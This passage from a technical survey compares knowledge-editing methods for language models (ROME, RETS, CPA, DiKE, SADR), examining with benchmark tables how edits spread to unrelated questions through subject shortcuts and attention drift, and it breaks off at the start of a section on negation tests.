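The imbalance is clear, but the ratios probably exaggerate it, because a ratio becomes very large when the original effect is close to zero. In one GPT-2 XL edit, which changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the largest effect at the subject rose about fourfold, from about 0.2 to 0.8. On average, the relation token also gains influence, so ROME doesn't entirely eliminate its effect on the prediction.

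#### Does it matter which relation the question is about?

If the shortcut were complete, the probability of the new answer would depend almost entirely on the subject, so that P(o* | s, r) ≈ P(o* | s). An edit should then damage the model's answers to all questions about the subject roughly equally, however closely each question resembles the edited fact.

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports results that allow a rough check. Its benchmark, FINE-KED, sorts same-subject prompts into three levels by how similar their relation is to the edited one. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3-8B lost at each level, calculated from the paper's scores.

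| Editor (points lost) | Least similar relations | Middle | Most similar relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 11.7 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| MEND | 9.6 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| ROME | 24.3 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| MEMIT | 16.5 | 25.4 | 18.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 13.0 | 21.1 | 13.5 |

Fine-tuning and MEND do much more damage when the relation is similar, so the relation clearly affects how far their edits spread. MEMIT and AlphaEdit do about as much damage to the least similar relations as to the most similar, as we would expect from a shortcut. ROME falls in between. However, the similarity levels also differ in subject matter. The easiest level includes questions about children and awards, the middle one includes places of birth and death, and the hardest includes capitals and heads of state. MEMIT and AlphaEdit have higher losses in the middle level, which suggests that subject matter has some effect too.

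### RETS moves the edit to the end of the relation

ROME's key can't reflect words that come after the subject. A key taken from a later token could, but Meng and colleagues had found that this worked worse in the layers they tried. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu and colleagues looked for a better layer by examining what the model has computed by the end of the prompt.

They used the model's output step to convert the last token's vector in each layer into a ranked list of words. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the list at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL included "English", "color" and "flu". By layer 35, it consisted almost entirely of languages and related words, such as "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "fluent". Across 1,000 prompts, the share of words that suited the relation rose until about layer 36 and then leveled off.

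This suggests that the model gathers possible answers to the relation at the last token and has largely finished by the middle-to-late layers. RETS therefore edits layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, layer 18 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 23 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. It uses a rank-one update like ROME's but takes the key at "by", the last token of "Microsoft is founded by". The prompt "Microsoft was founded in the year" has a different key, so the edit doesn't have to affect it.

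The drawback is that "Amazon is founded by" ends in the same words and may have a similar key. RETS counters this with a subject constraint, which penalizes changes to the block's output for prompts about other subjects. Liu and colleagues collected keys from 20,000 CounterFact prompts for this purpose. If K_r holds these keys, the edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ((C + K_r K_rᵀ)⁻¹k*)ᵀ

This is ROME's formula with C replaced by C + K_r K_rᵀ and Λ scaled to match. A two-dimensional example shows what the extra term does. Let the first number in each key stand for "founded by" and the second for "Microsoft". Let C be the identity matrix, and let the constraint consist of eight prompts about other founders, each with the key (1, 0).

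| Prompt | Key | Share of the edit without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft is founded by | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon is founded by | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Microsoft is headquartered in | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The constraint reduces the edit's effect on the Amazon prompt but increases its effect on the question about Microsoft's headquarters. In this example, the shares for those two prompts must add up to 1, because the share is a linear function of the key and (1, 1) is the sum of the other two keys. Real keys are less restrictive because they come from a nonlinear function and have thousands of entries, some of which may respond only to a particular combination of subject and relation.

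#### How well RETS works

To test RETS, Liu and colleagues added same-subject prompts to CounterFact. They call the extended dataset COUNTERFACT_RS in a later paper. They sorted the edited subjects into people, locations, organizations and products, then wrote several prompts by hand for each category, using relations that don't occur in CounterFact. An edited model passes if it still assigns a higher probability to the unedited model's top answer than to the edit target.

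*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) calls this kind of test "contrastive candidate comparison", as opposed to checking the model's answer against a reference. Such a test can miss errors like the model saying that Messi plays for Shanghai Shenhua, because it would compare only "FC Barcelona" with "Chinese". The prompts also cover whole categories of subjects, so some of the answers may depend on the edited fact.

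On GPT-J, the subject constraint has roughly the effect expected from the example. Without it, the edited model passes 90.7% of same-subject prompts but only 23.7% of same-relation prompts. With it, the scores are 83.3% and 65.5%. The constraint therefore raises the score on other subjects by 42 points and lowers the score on the edited subject by 7, a much better tradeoff than is possible in the simple example.

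RETS matches ROME on efficacy but does worse on same-relation prompts, paraphrases and fluency. On GPT-J, ROME passes 79.4% of same-relation prompts and 99.0% of paraphrases, while RETS passes 74.2% of paraphrases. The fluency score, which drops when generated text becomes repetitive, is 620.5 with ROME and 542.4 with RETS. Without the subject constraint, RETS scores 618.1, so the constraint causes nearly all of the loss. Liu and colleagues think the constraint disturbs other associations stored in the same matrix.

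The similarity between keys helps to explain the other losses. An edit at the last relation token should carry over to "Microsoft was established by" but not to "Amazon is founded by". This is difficult because the average cosine similarity between keys at that token was 0.54 for prompts with the same wording but different subjects, and 0.39 for paraphrases of the same question.

Liu and colleagues describe RETS as the most balanced editor overall. Their average of the four pass rates supports this on GPT-2 XL, where RETS scores highest at 79.7 and PMET scores 79.3. It does not on GPT-J, where RETS scores 80.7, below ROME at 81.7 and PMET at 83.5.

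### Causal Path Alignment sets a target at the relation

CPA goes back to editing the subject and changes the search for the target vector. The 2025 paper calls the method TOP, for two-stage optimization process, and the 2026 revision renames it. It replaces ROME's single search with two shorter ones:

1. Relation anchoring looks for a state at the end of the prompt that produces the new answer. While the model reads "Microsoft is founded by", the search adjusts the vector at "by" in a chosen layer until "Steve Jobs" becomes likely. The result is h*.
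2. Trajectory alignment looks for a subject vector that leads to that state. It adjusts the edited block's output at "Microsoft" until the model, running normally from there, produces h* at "by".

The two losses are

L₁(h) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P(o* | h, pⱼ) + KL penalty

L₂(v) = ‖F(v, p) − h*‖

Here p is the edit prompt, pⱼ is the same prompt with one of N random texts in front, and F(v, p) is the vector the model computes at "by" when the block outputs v at "Microsoft". The KL penalty discourages changes to other predictions, as in ROME. ROME's usual update then writes v into the matrix. On GPT-J, CPA edits the sixth layer and takes h* from the eleventh.

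The new answer appears only in L₁. Trajectory alignment rewards the subject vector for producing the right state at "by", not for making "Steve Jobs" likely by any route. This reduces the pressure to store the answer in the subject vector in a form that later layers will use for any question.

#### Does the answer depend only on the state at the relation?

Liu and colleagues derive the two searches from a joint probability. They want the subject vector v to produce both the relation state h_r and the new answer:

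P(o*, h_r | v) = P(o* | h_r, v) · P(h_r | v) ≈ P(o* | h_r) · P(h_r | v)

The equality is the chain rule. The approximation assumes that the subject vector provides no further information about the answer once the state at "by" is known.

In a transformer, this is guaranteed only if h_r comes from the last layer. CPA takes it from layer 11 of GPT-J. Much of the subject's information reaches the end of the prompt only from about layer 15 onward, the layer that Learn the Inference uses, so CPA fixes its target state before most of that information has arrived. In each of the 17 layers after layer 11, attention can bypass the target state and bring in more information directly from "Microsoft". SADR, the method of Wang and colleagues, restricts this route.

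The approximation also hides a mismatch between the two searches. Relation anchoring finds a state that gives "Steve Jobs" while the later layers still have access to the old subject vector, but after trajectory alignment they have access to a new one. A perfect match at layer 11 therefore doesn't guarantee the new answer. The mismatch seems small on GPT-J, where 99.6% of edits succeed. On GPT-2 XL, Liu and colleagues had to edit two layers in succession because the new objective changed the prediction less.

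The derivation is best read as motivation for the method. CPA could reduce the shortcut even when the assumption fails, because trajectory alignment never directly trains the subject vector to promote the new answer. But neither loss includes another relation, so training doesn't require the model to keep 1975 as Microsoft's founding year.

Causal tracing supports the claim that CPA reduces reliance on the subject. On GPT-J, the RIE at the subject falls from 4.6 with ROME to 2.0 with CPA. The RIE at the relation also falls, from 2.2 to 1.7, so the gap between the two narrows only because the subject contributes less.

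#### Choosing the layer

In an ablation, each of CPA's two phases failed when used alone, in opposite directions. Choosing the layer that provides h* also involves a trade-off. As Liu and colleagues moved it upward from just above the edited layer, same-subject scores fell, then rose again near the output. Paraphrase scores rose and then fell, so the same layers that gave the best generalization to new wordings also caused the most damage to the subject's other facts.

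They explain this as overfitting to the wording of the relation. Trajectory alignment converges very quickly and fits the exact words of the prompt if the layer is close to the edit, and relation anchoring does the same if the layer is close to the output. CPA's same-subject scores therefore depend partly on the choice of layer, and a different layer would give better paraphrase scores but worse same-subject scores.

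### Comparing the editors on COUNTERFACT_RS

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 edits from COUNTERFACT_RS, made one at a time. All columns except fluency give the percentage of prompts passed.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Same relation, other subject | Same subject, other relation | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 100.0 | 622.1 |
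| GPT-J, ROME | 100.0 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 52.8 | 621.0 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 100.0 | 95.2 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 621.5 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 60.4 | 621.4 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0 | 74.9 | 61.4 | 81.5 | 530.6 |
| GPT-J, CPA | 99.6 | 82.4 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 618.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 99.8 | 98.2 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 625.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 100.0 | 90.6 | 67.3 | 64.7 | 624.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 99.1 | 83.6 | 65.0 | 626.3 |
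| Qwen2.5-7B, CPA | 96.2 | 72.0 | 84.0 | 92.2 | 623.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 624.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 100.0 | 95.5 | 79.8 | 66.7 | 625.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RETS | 92.0 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 83.2 | 591.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CPA | 99.5 | 74.0 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 620.5 |

On GPT-J, CPA beats RETS on every measure except efficacy, where the two are almost equal. CPA preserves answers about other subjects without a separate constraint and keeps fluency near normal. On same-subject prompts, AlphaEdit does somewhat better than ROME with GPT-J and somewhat worse with Qwen2.5-7B, so protecting existing keys does not consistently help on these prompts.

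CPA's main drawback is that the edit carries over less well to other wordings. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scores 21.5 points higher than ROME on same-subject prompts but 26.2 points lower on paraphrases, with the model still favoring the old answer on more than a quarter of them. CPA's plain average across the four percentages is 86.1 on this model, below AlphaEdit at 86.9 and ROME at 87.7, although Liu and colleagues call it the most balanced method. The choice between CPA and ROME depends on whether a missed paraphrase or a false founding date would do more harm.

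The improvement on same-subject prompts also comes partly from the scoring. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability of the correct answer (CAP) was 9.3% with ROME and 8.5% with CPA. CPA therefore seems to pass more comparisons by making the edit target less likely, without making the correct answer more likely. Learn the Inference had much the same weakness on EVOKE.

Weaker edits could explain some of CPA's improvement, but not all of it. On GPT-2 XL, CPA and MEMIT have nearly the same paraphrase scores (78.3 and 79.3), but CPA passes 72.2% of same-subject prompts, compared with 61.5% for MEMIT. CPA also has higher efficacy (98.7% compared with 94.0%).

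On GPT-J, Learn the Inference restored 29% of the same-subject EOS that ROME had lost on EVOKE, but lowered paraphrase scores by 3 points. CPA restored 65% of ROME's loss on COUNTERFACT_RS, but lowered paraphrase scores by 15 points. The prompts differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but CPA appears to remove more of the overfitting and more of the useful generalization. On Qwen2.5-7B, an edit takes about 20 seconds with either method, compared with about 15 for ROME.

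#### Questions and batches of edits

CPA works less well when the edit prompt is a question. On 1,500 GPT-J edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, its efficacy was 87.1% and its paraphrase score was 71.0%, compared with 99.9% and 94.2% for ROME. In a question such as "What was the name of the architect who worked on Lahti Town Hall?", the relation comes before the subject, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the last token may not hold a reliable representation of the relation. Every editor scored 26.8% or 26.9% on the dataset's specificity test, about the same as the unedited model, so the test can't show whether CPA did less damage than the other editors.

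They also tried making 100 edits at once. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues designed for this purpose, reached 100% efficacy on GPT-J but passed only 44.7% of same-subject prompts. CPA passed 75.7%, though its efficacy was lower, at 89.1%. Its same-relation score fell from 82.0% for single edits to 73.3%.

### Evidence from other researchers

The group that devised RETS and CPA also built COUNTERFACT_RS and produced all the scores in the comparison above. Its two papers report fairly similar scores for RETS on GPT-J (83.3% and 81.5% on same-subject prompts), but no other group seems to have tested either method. Other researchers have confirmed the problem and tried another way of including the relation in the edit.

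Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on EVOKE, propose DiKE, an editor that uses the relation to decide which part of the subject's vector to change. Before any editing, they train a small network to split the vector into a part related to the edited relation and a part unrelated to it. The model should still answer the question about the edited relation when the related part replaces the full vector, and questions about the subject's other relations when the unrelated part replaces it.

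To change Microsoft's founder, DiKE adjusts the related part until "Steve Jobs" becomes likely, then recombines the two parts. Its weight update also penalizes changes to the unrelated part. The block still retrieves the result with a key for "Microsoft", so the relation doesn't affect the lookup. Unlike CPA, DiKE learns from examples of other facts that an edit should leave unchanged. The network needs training only once, and only 1.39% of the subjects in FINE-KED also appear in its training data.

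The same-subject scores below come from FINE-KED, averaged over its three levels, and the paraphrase scores come from CounterFact.

| Editor (%) | GPT-J, same subject | GPT-J, paraphrase | Llama-3-8B, same subject | Llama-3-8B, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 19.2 | 80.9 | 10.9 |
| ROME | 50.3 | 99.7 | 53.0 | 98.9 |
| MEMIT | 59.7 | 95.2 | 61.5 | 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.2 | 96.9 | 65.6 | 93.5 |
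| DiKE | 71.3 | 96.1 | 70.6 | 96.6 |

The damage from ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-J is close to what Liu and colleagues measured, and the three editors rank in the same order, which confirms the failure with different prompts. DiKE recovers a little under half of the points that MEMIT loses and, unlike CPA, doesn't lower paraphrase scores. These results too come from the method's designers, on their own benchmark.

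Zhang and colleagues also gave MEMIT several other facts about the subject to preserve during each edit. This raised its same-subject score from 59.7% to 65.9% on GPT-J and from 61.5% to 66.3% on Llama-3-8B. These gains are about half of DiKE's improvement over MEMIT. The method needs no separate network, but someone has to supply suitable facts for every edit.

Ye and colleagues argue that the ambiguity in ROME's loss affects any editor that only fits the edit prompt. Many models would answer that prompt correctly but differ in their answers to other prompts. Which of them the edit produces depends on the editor's design and on details of the optimization, which can override the intended design.

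To support this, they built a simple baseline that changes only a few hyperparameters, and it outperformed MEMIT with Learn the Inference. The result is notable because some of the same researchers developed Learn the Inference. It also suggests a control for CPA, whose losses, stopping thresholds and penalty weights all differ from ROME's. Tuning ROME to match CPA's paraphrase score would show how much of CPA's improvement comes from setting a target at the relation and how much from a gentler search.

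## How attention spreads the new answer to other questions

An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location changes the model's vector for "Tower", but the wrong answer appears at the end of the question. Only attention moves information between tokens, so it must carry the new answer there. Wang and colleagues found that an edited model also attends to the edited subject more strongly than before. They call this change attention drift and devised a way to limit it during the edit.

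### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), and they divide the process into three steps:

1. Early feed-forward blocks add many properties of the subject to the vector at the last token of its name.
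2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers picks out the relevant property of the subject and copies it to that last token.

Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and can attend to different tokens. Geva and colleagues tested the account by blocking attention from the last token to the subject in a band of neighboring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the prompt's other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the subject's properties do.

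They also converted the subject's vector into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the output of the early feed-forward blocks cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention output cut it by less than 30%.

For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer. It ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads must select it from many other candidates. These word rankings only approximate what a vector contains, and the prompts covered only facts that the model already knew.

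Some heads are less selective. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "subject heads" that attend mostly to the subject and extract its properties even when the prompt asks for something else, which the paper calls misfiring. In an unedited model, more relevant contributions presumably outweigh these stray ones. After an edit, though, a subject head could promote "New York" in answer to any question about the Eiffel Tower.

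The account may not hold for every model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and found that it fits GPT models and largely fits Llama. But in Qwen-based models, the earliest attention layers contributed more at the subject than the feed-forward blocks did. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* also reports that attention plays a substantial part in storing facts, especially in earlier layers. These results mainly cast doubt on the first step of the account, and later heads could still copy the answer in the same way. Wang and colleagues didn't test a Qwen model, so their explanation is less certain for Qwen models, which also overfit heavily.

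### Following the edited Eiffel Tower through the model

Wang and colleagues used ROME to edit the feed-forward block in layer 5 of GPT-J, below the layers where attention extracts the answer. The edit adds a strong signal for "New York" to the vector at "Tower". When the prompt is "Eiffel Tower is located in", attention heads in later layers copy that signal to the last token, as intended. When the prompt is "The color of Eiffel Tower is", they may also copy it, and the model then answers "New York".

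The model can also give the new answer for a different subject. In "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in", the last token can attend to both "Louvre Museum" and the edited subject, "Eiffel Tower". If it attends too much to "Eiffel Tower", the model completes the sentence about the Louvre with "New York".

The edit can affect a head in two ways, which a simplified formula for its output at the last token shows:

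output = Σᵢ wᵢUxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i, and the matrix U determines what the head copies from it. The head computes the score sᵢ from xᵢ and the last token's vector, then converts the scores into weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Changing the vector at "Tower" therefore changes what the head copies from that token (Ux) and how much it copies (w), and the change in w is called attention drift.

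Suppose an attention head gives "color" a score of 2, "Tower" 1 and "is" 0. The weight on "Tower" is then 24%. If the edit raises the score for "Tower" to 4, its weight rises to 87%, and the weight on "color" falls from 67% to 12%. Because the weights add up to 100%, extra attention to the subject reduces the attention left for other words.

### How often the errors occur

Wang and colleagues combined equal numbers of edits from CounterFact and a similar Wikidata-based dataset, and used GPT-4 to remove questions whose answers might depend on the edit.

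Scores fell most on same-subject prompts, where ROME cut GPT-J's score from about 80% to 12%. On prefix-distraction prompts, the score fell from 61.99% to 30.42% with ROME and to 39.79% with PMET, similar to what Zhang and colleagues found on EVOKE. After ROME edits, the average probability on these prompts was 24.9% for the edit target and 10.5% for the right answer.

MEMIT's same-subject result is less certain because the paper gives two scores for GPT-J, 17.44% and 25.78%. The lower score probably belongs to Llama-3-8B, since the paper prints the same row of results for that model. In that row, the right answer's average probability on same-relation prompts is 10.38%, close to unedited Llama's 11.22% but well above unedited GPT-J's 6.18%. MEMIT's score for GPT-J is therefore probably 25.78%, which would mean it does about as much damage as PMET, which scored 27.68%, and less than ROME.

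### Copying the edited model's outputs into the original

To find which outputs carry the error, Wang and colleagues ran a ROME-edited GPT-J on a prompt and saved the outputs of its attention and feed-forward blocks. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompt, but replaced its outputs at one token in six neighboring layers with the saved ones. If the right answer became less likely, the saved outputs carried some of the error.

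With prefix distraction, the full edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Copying feed-forward outputs from around the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs at the last token in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points. These two effects add up to more than the full edit's effect because they overlap. The edited block creates the signal, and attention passes it on. Same-subject prompts showed a similar pattern.

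The test shows that attention outputs at the last token are enough to reproduce about 70% of the damage. It can't show that attention drift is responsible, because a head's output depends on both its attention weights (w) and the content it copies (Ux). Even if the head attended to "Tower" exactly as before, it would copy different content because the vector there has been edited.

### Correlating attention drift with the wrong answer

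Wang and colleagues next measured how much the edit changed the attention weights. For each prompt, they calculated the KL divergence between the last token's attention weights before and after the edit, and added it up over the heads in the layers that had mattered most. This total had a correlation with the edit target's probability of 0.62 on same-subject prompts and 0.49 on prefix-distraction prompts, so it statistically accounts for about 38% and 24% of the variation in that probability.

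The size of the edit doesn't fully explain why attention drift and errors occur together. The correlation between how far the edit moved the subject's vector and the edit target's probability was only 0.31 on same-subject prompts and 0.01 with prefix distraction. Drift and errors could still have another common cause. For example, a vector that promotes "New York" especially strongly might also attract more attention.

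They then tried to find which part of the drift does the most harm. The next table compares three measures, each summed over the layers.

| Measure of drift | Correlation, same subject | Correlation, prefix distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the subject, most affected head in each layer | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Attention to the subject, all heads | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Attention to other tokens, most affected head in each layer | 0.42 | 0.49 |

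Wang and colleagues conclude that the main trigger is certain heads attending too much to the subject. The prefix-distraction results offer some support for this, but on same-subject prompts the difference between 0.53 and 0.50 is too small to show that a few heads matter more than the rest. Both figures are also below the 0.62 for the overall measure.

### Restoring the original attention weights

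The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the attention weights directly. Wang and colleagues saved the unedited model's attention weights for a prompt, then used them in ten consecutive layers of the edited model. This changed only how much the heads attended to each token. The edited vector at "Tower" was still there, so heads that attended to it could still copy the signal for "New York".

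Restoring the weights in the middle and upper layers cut the edit target's probability by 54.0% on one kind of prompt and 89.6% on the other. The right answer's probability rose by 28.6% and 739.2% respectively. The paper doesn't state explicitly which figures belong to which prompts, but the larger changes almost certainly come from the same-subject prompts. If they came from the prefix-distraction prompts, the right answer's probability would have risen from about 10% to 88%, far above the 14% it has in the unedited model.

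Even on same-subject prompts, a 739.2% rise from the reported average of 3.3% would give about 28%, three times the unedited model's 8.8%. The experiment may have used a different sample of prompts, so this figure isn't a reliable estimate of how much knowledge the model recovered. The fall in the edit target's probability is more plausible, since applying it to the average of 48.4% would leave about 5%.

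A finer version of the experiment restored only the score that determines how strongly the last token attends to the subject's last token. This worked almost as well as restoring all the weights. Together, these results are good evidence that extra attention to the subject causes much of the overfitting in ROME-edited GPT-J.

The experiment doesn't show that an edit could work without the extra attention. It tested only questions whose answers the edit should not change, and the model also has to attend to "Tower" to give the intended answer.

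#### Editing without changing attention

Wang and colleagues addressed this problem separately with 100 edits to GPT-2 XL. ROME's search for a target vector can make the new answer more likely by increasing attention to the subject. They blocked gradients from passing through the attention weights, so the search could improve only what the attention heads copied. The resulting vector could still change the attention weights, but gradients no longer steered the search toward doing so.

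The edits split into two groups of roughly equal size, an easy group where the new answer still reached a probability above 95% and a hard group where it didn't.

| Facts and method (% of prompts passed) | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Prefix distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, unedited | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Easy, ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Easy, gradients blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard, unedited | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
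| Hard, ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Hard, gradients blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

For easy facts, blocking the gradients removed most of the prefix-distraction damage but lowered the paraphrase score by 9 points. For hard facts, it also made many edits fail. Facts that were harder to edit this way had shown more attention drift under ordinary ROME (correlation 0.748).

The search therefore seems to create a subject shortcut in one way by attracting attention, and some edits rely heavily on this. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) go further in *One Mask to Rule Them All* and argue that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed through excess attention. If so, removing all the excess attention would also remove many of the edits.

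### Selective Attention Drift Restriction

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), which adds a penalty to the search for the target vector. The penalty applies only to heads that attend unusually strongly to the subject.

For each layer, SADR finds the largest weight that any head in the unedited model places on the last subject token. It restrains a head only if the trial edit pushes that head's weight above this maximum. The following weights for three heads in one layer are invented.

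| Head | Weight on "Tower" before | Weight with the trial edit | Restrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 45% | No |
| B | 30% | 70% | Yes |
| C | 50% | 40% | No |

The original maximum is 50%, so only head B is over the limit. SADR penalizes it until its weight falls to 50% or below. SADR does not penalize head A, even though that head's attention to the subject has more than quadrupled, so the method can leave a lot of drift uncorrected.

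If z is the trial vector, the penalty is

L_SADR(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σ_l Σ_{h∈H} KL(W_{l,h}(Sⱼ) ‖ Wᶻ_{l,h}(Sⱼ))

Sⱼ is the edit prompt with one of N random texts in front. W_{l,h} is the last token's attention weights in head h of layer l before the edit, and Wᶻ_{l,h} is the same weights with z in place. H is the set of heads in layer l that are over the limit for Sⱼ. The search minimizes L(z) + γL_SADR(z), where L is the editor's usual loss and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

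Restraining only the heads over the limit worked better than restraining every head, both for the success of the edit and for other questions, so some drift appears to be useful. The strength of the penalty, γ, mattered little. On 500 edits to GPT-J, the same-subject score stayed at about 34% as γ rose from 0.005 to 0.08.

The penalty uses only the edit prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower is located in". That prompt doesn't mention the tower's color or the Louvre, so SADR depends on the penalty's limits also holding for questions that the search never includes.

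#### Results on five models

Wang and colleagues tested SADR on models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of prompts the models passed with ROME alone and with SADR added.

| Model | Same subject: unedited | ROME | ROME + SADR | Prefix distraction: unedited | ROME | ROME + SADR | Paraphrase: ROME | ROME + SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 85.7 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 89.8 |
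| GPT-J (6B) | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.7 | 29.4 | 47.7 | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.9 | 34.9 | 56.3 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 59.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 83.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 | 98.8 | 96.1 |

SADR recovers roughly 40% to 60% of the points that ROME loses to prefix distraction, but only 16% to 36% of those it loses on same-subject prompts. The paper's largest relative improvement on same-subject prompts, 130.9%, is for GPT-NeoX, where the score rises from 15.1% to 34.9%. The edited model still fails nearly two-thirds of these prompts.

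Wang and colleagues suggest that the edit may erase or obscure other information about the subject. If the vector for "Tower" no longer contains the color, normal attention to that word can't recover it. With prefix distraction, the right answer depends on the Louvre, and the edit may have left the Louvre's vector largely unchanged.

SADR also improved the same-subject score of MEMIT and PMET on all five models, but never to the level of the unedited model. The largest gain was for MEMIT on Llama-2-13B, from 15.9% to 48.2%. SADR also helped on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense rather than of related facts. When the edited fact was stated before each question, GPT-NeoX edited with PMET scored 64.7%, compared with 76.5% for the unedited model. SADR raised the edited model's score to 71.6%.

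#### What the restriction costs

Edits still nearly always work on the original prompt. Efficacy falls by at most about 0.2 points with ROME on any of the five models, but by 2.5 points with MEMIT on GPT-NeoX. Wang and colleagues report a loss below 3% on edit prompts and paraphrases, but on GPT-J the paraphrase score falls by 3.2 points with ROME and 3.6 with PMET.

SADR weakens the edit on paraphrases more than these pass rates show. On GPT-J, it lowers the average probability of the new answer on paraphrases from 76.9% to 53.7% with ROME, and from 54.8% to 34.9% with PMET. The new answer usually remains more likely than the old one, so the pass rate barely changes, but the model would produce the new answer less often when generating text.

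A weaker edit can reduce overfitting by itself, so Wang and colleagues compared SADR with simpler ways of weakening ROME. They varied the number of search steps, the learning rate and the weight of the penalty on essence drift. At similar levels of edit success, SADR did less damage to other answers. The comparison used average probabilities, so it also includes losses on paraphrases that don't show up in pass rates. This is good evidence that restricting attention does more than weaken the edit.

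On GPT-J, SADR recovers 23% of ROME's same-subject loss but lowers the paraphrase score by about 3 points. Learn the Inference has roughly the same trade-off, although the test prompts differ, while CPA recovers more of the loss but lowers paraphrase scores further. SADR also adds little time, increasing one ROME edit to GPT-J from 7.8 to 9.7 seconds. All the tests covered single edits, so the results may not apply to large batches or long sequences of edits.

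#### Editors that work differently

To test whether the remedy works only with locate-then-edit methods, Wang and colleagues added an attention penalty to the training of MEND and WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory. The unedited model's scores in this test are identical to GPT-J's.

With the penalty, the same-subject score rose from 24.5% to 39.7% for MEND and from 25.2% to 36.4% for WISE. Their prefix-distraction scores remained very low, at 7.4% and 12.7%, compared with 62.0% for the unedited model. MEND also passed only 11.9% of same-relation prompts, almost the same as without the penalty. Those prompts don't mention the edited subject, so limiting attention to it can't stop MEND from giving the new answer.

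## Negation and true-or-false tests of what the edit attached to

Extra attention to the edited subject helps explain how the new answer reaches other questions, but it doesn't show whether the edit attached that answer to the meaning of the edited sentence or only to some of its words. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by adding the word "not", which reverses a sentence's meaning without changing its other words.

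They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine locate-then-edit methods: MEMIT, PMET, AlphaEdit, MEMIT with Learn the Inference (MEMIT-LTI), EMMET, RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and NAMET. The last five mostly add regularization or change the optimization. For each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, each batch on top of the last. The results therefore describe heavily edited models, whereas most of the earlier experiments made single edits.

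### Editing and asking with "is" and "is not"

For example, one CounterFact edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The sentence used for the edit can be positive ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") or negative ("is not English"), and the test query can end in "is" or "is not".

| Edit | Query | Correct completion | What the edited models tend to answer |
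|---|---|---|---|
| is English | is | English | English |
| is English | is not | another language, such as French | English |
| is not English | is not | English | English |
| is not English | is | French | English |

In the third row, "German" would also be correct. In the last row, the edit should not change the model's answer, because French was already her mother tongue.

The next table gives the percentage of CounterFact queries on which the output exactly matched the edit target. A high score is good when both the edit and the query contain "not" or neither does, and bad when only one does. The column headings give the edit first and the query second.

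| Editor | Llama: is / is | is / is not | is not / is not | is not / is | Qwen: is / is | is / is not | is not / is not | is not / is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
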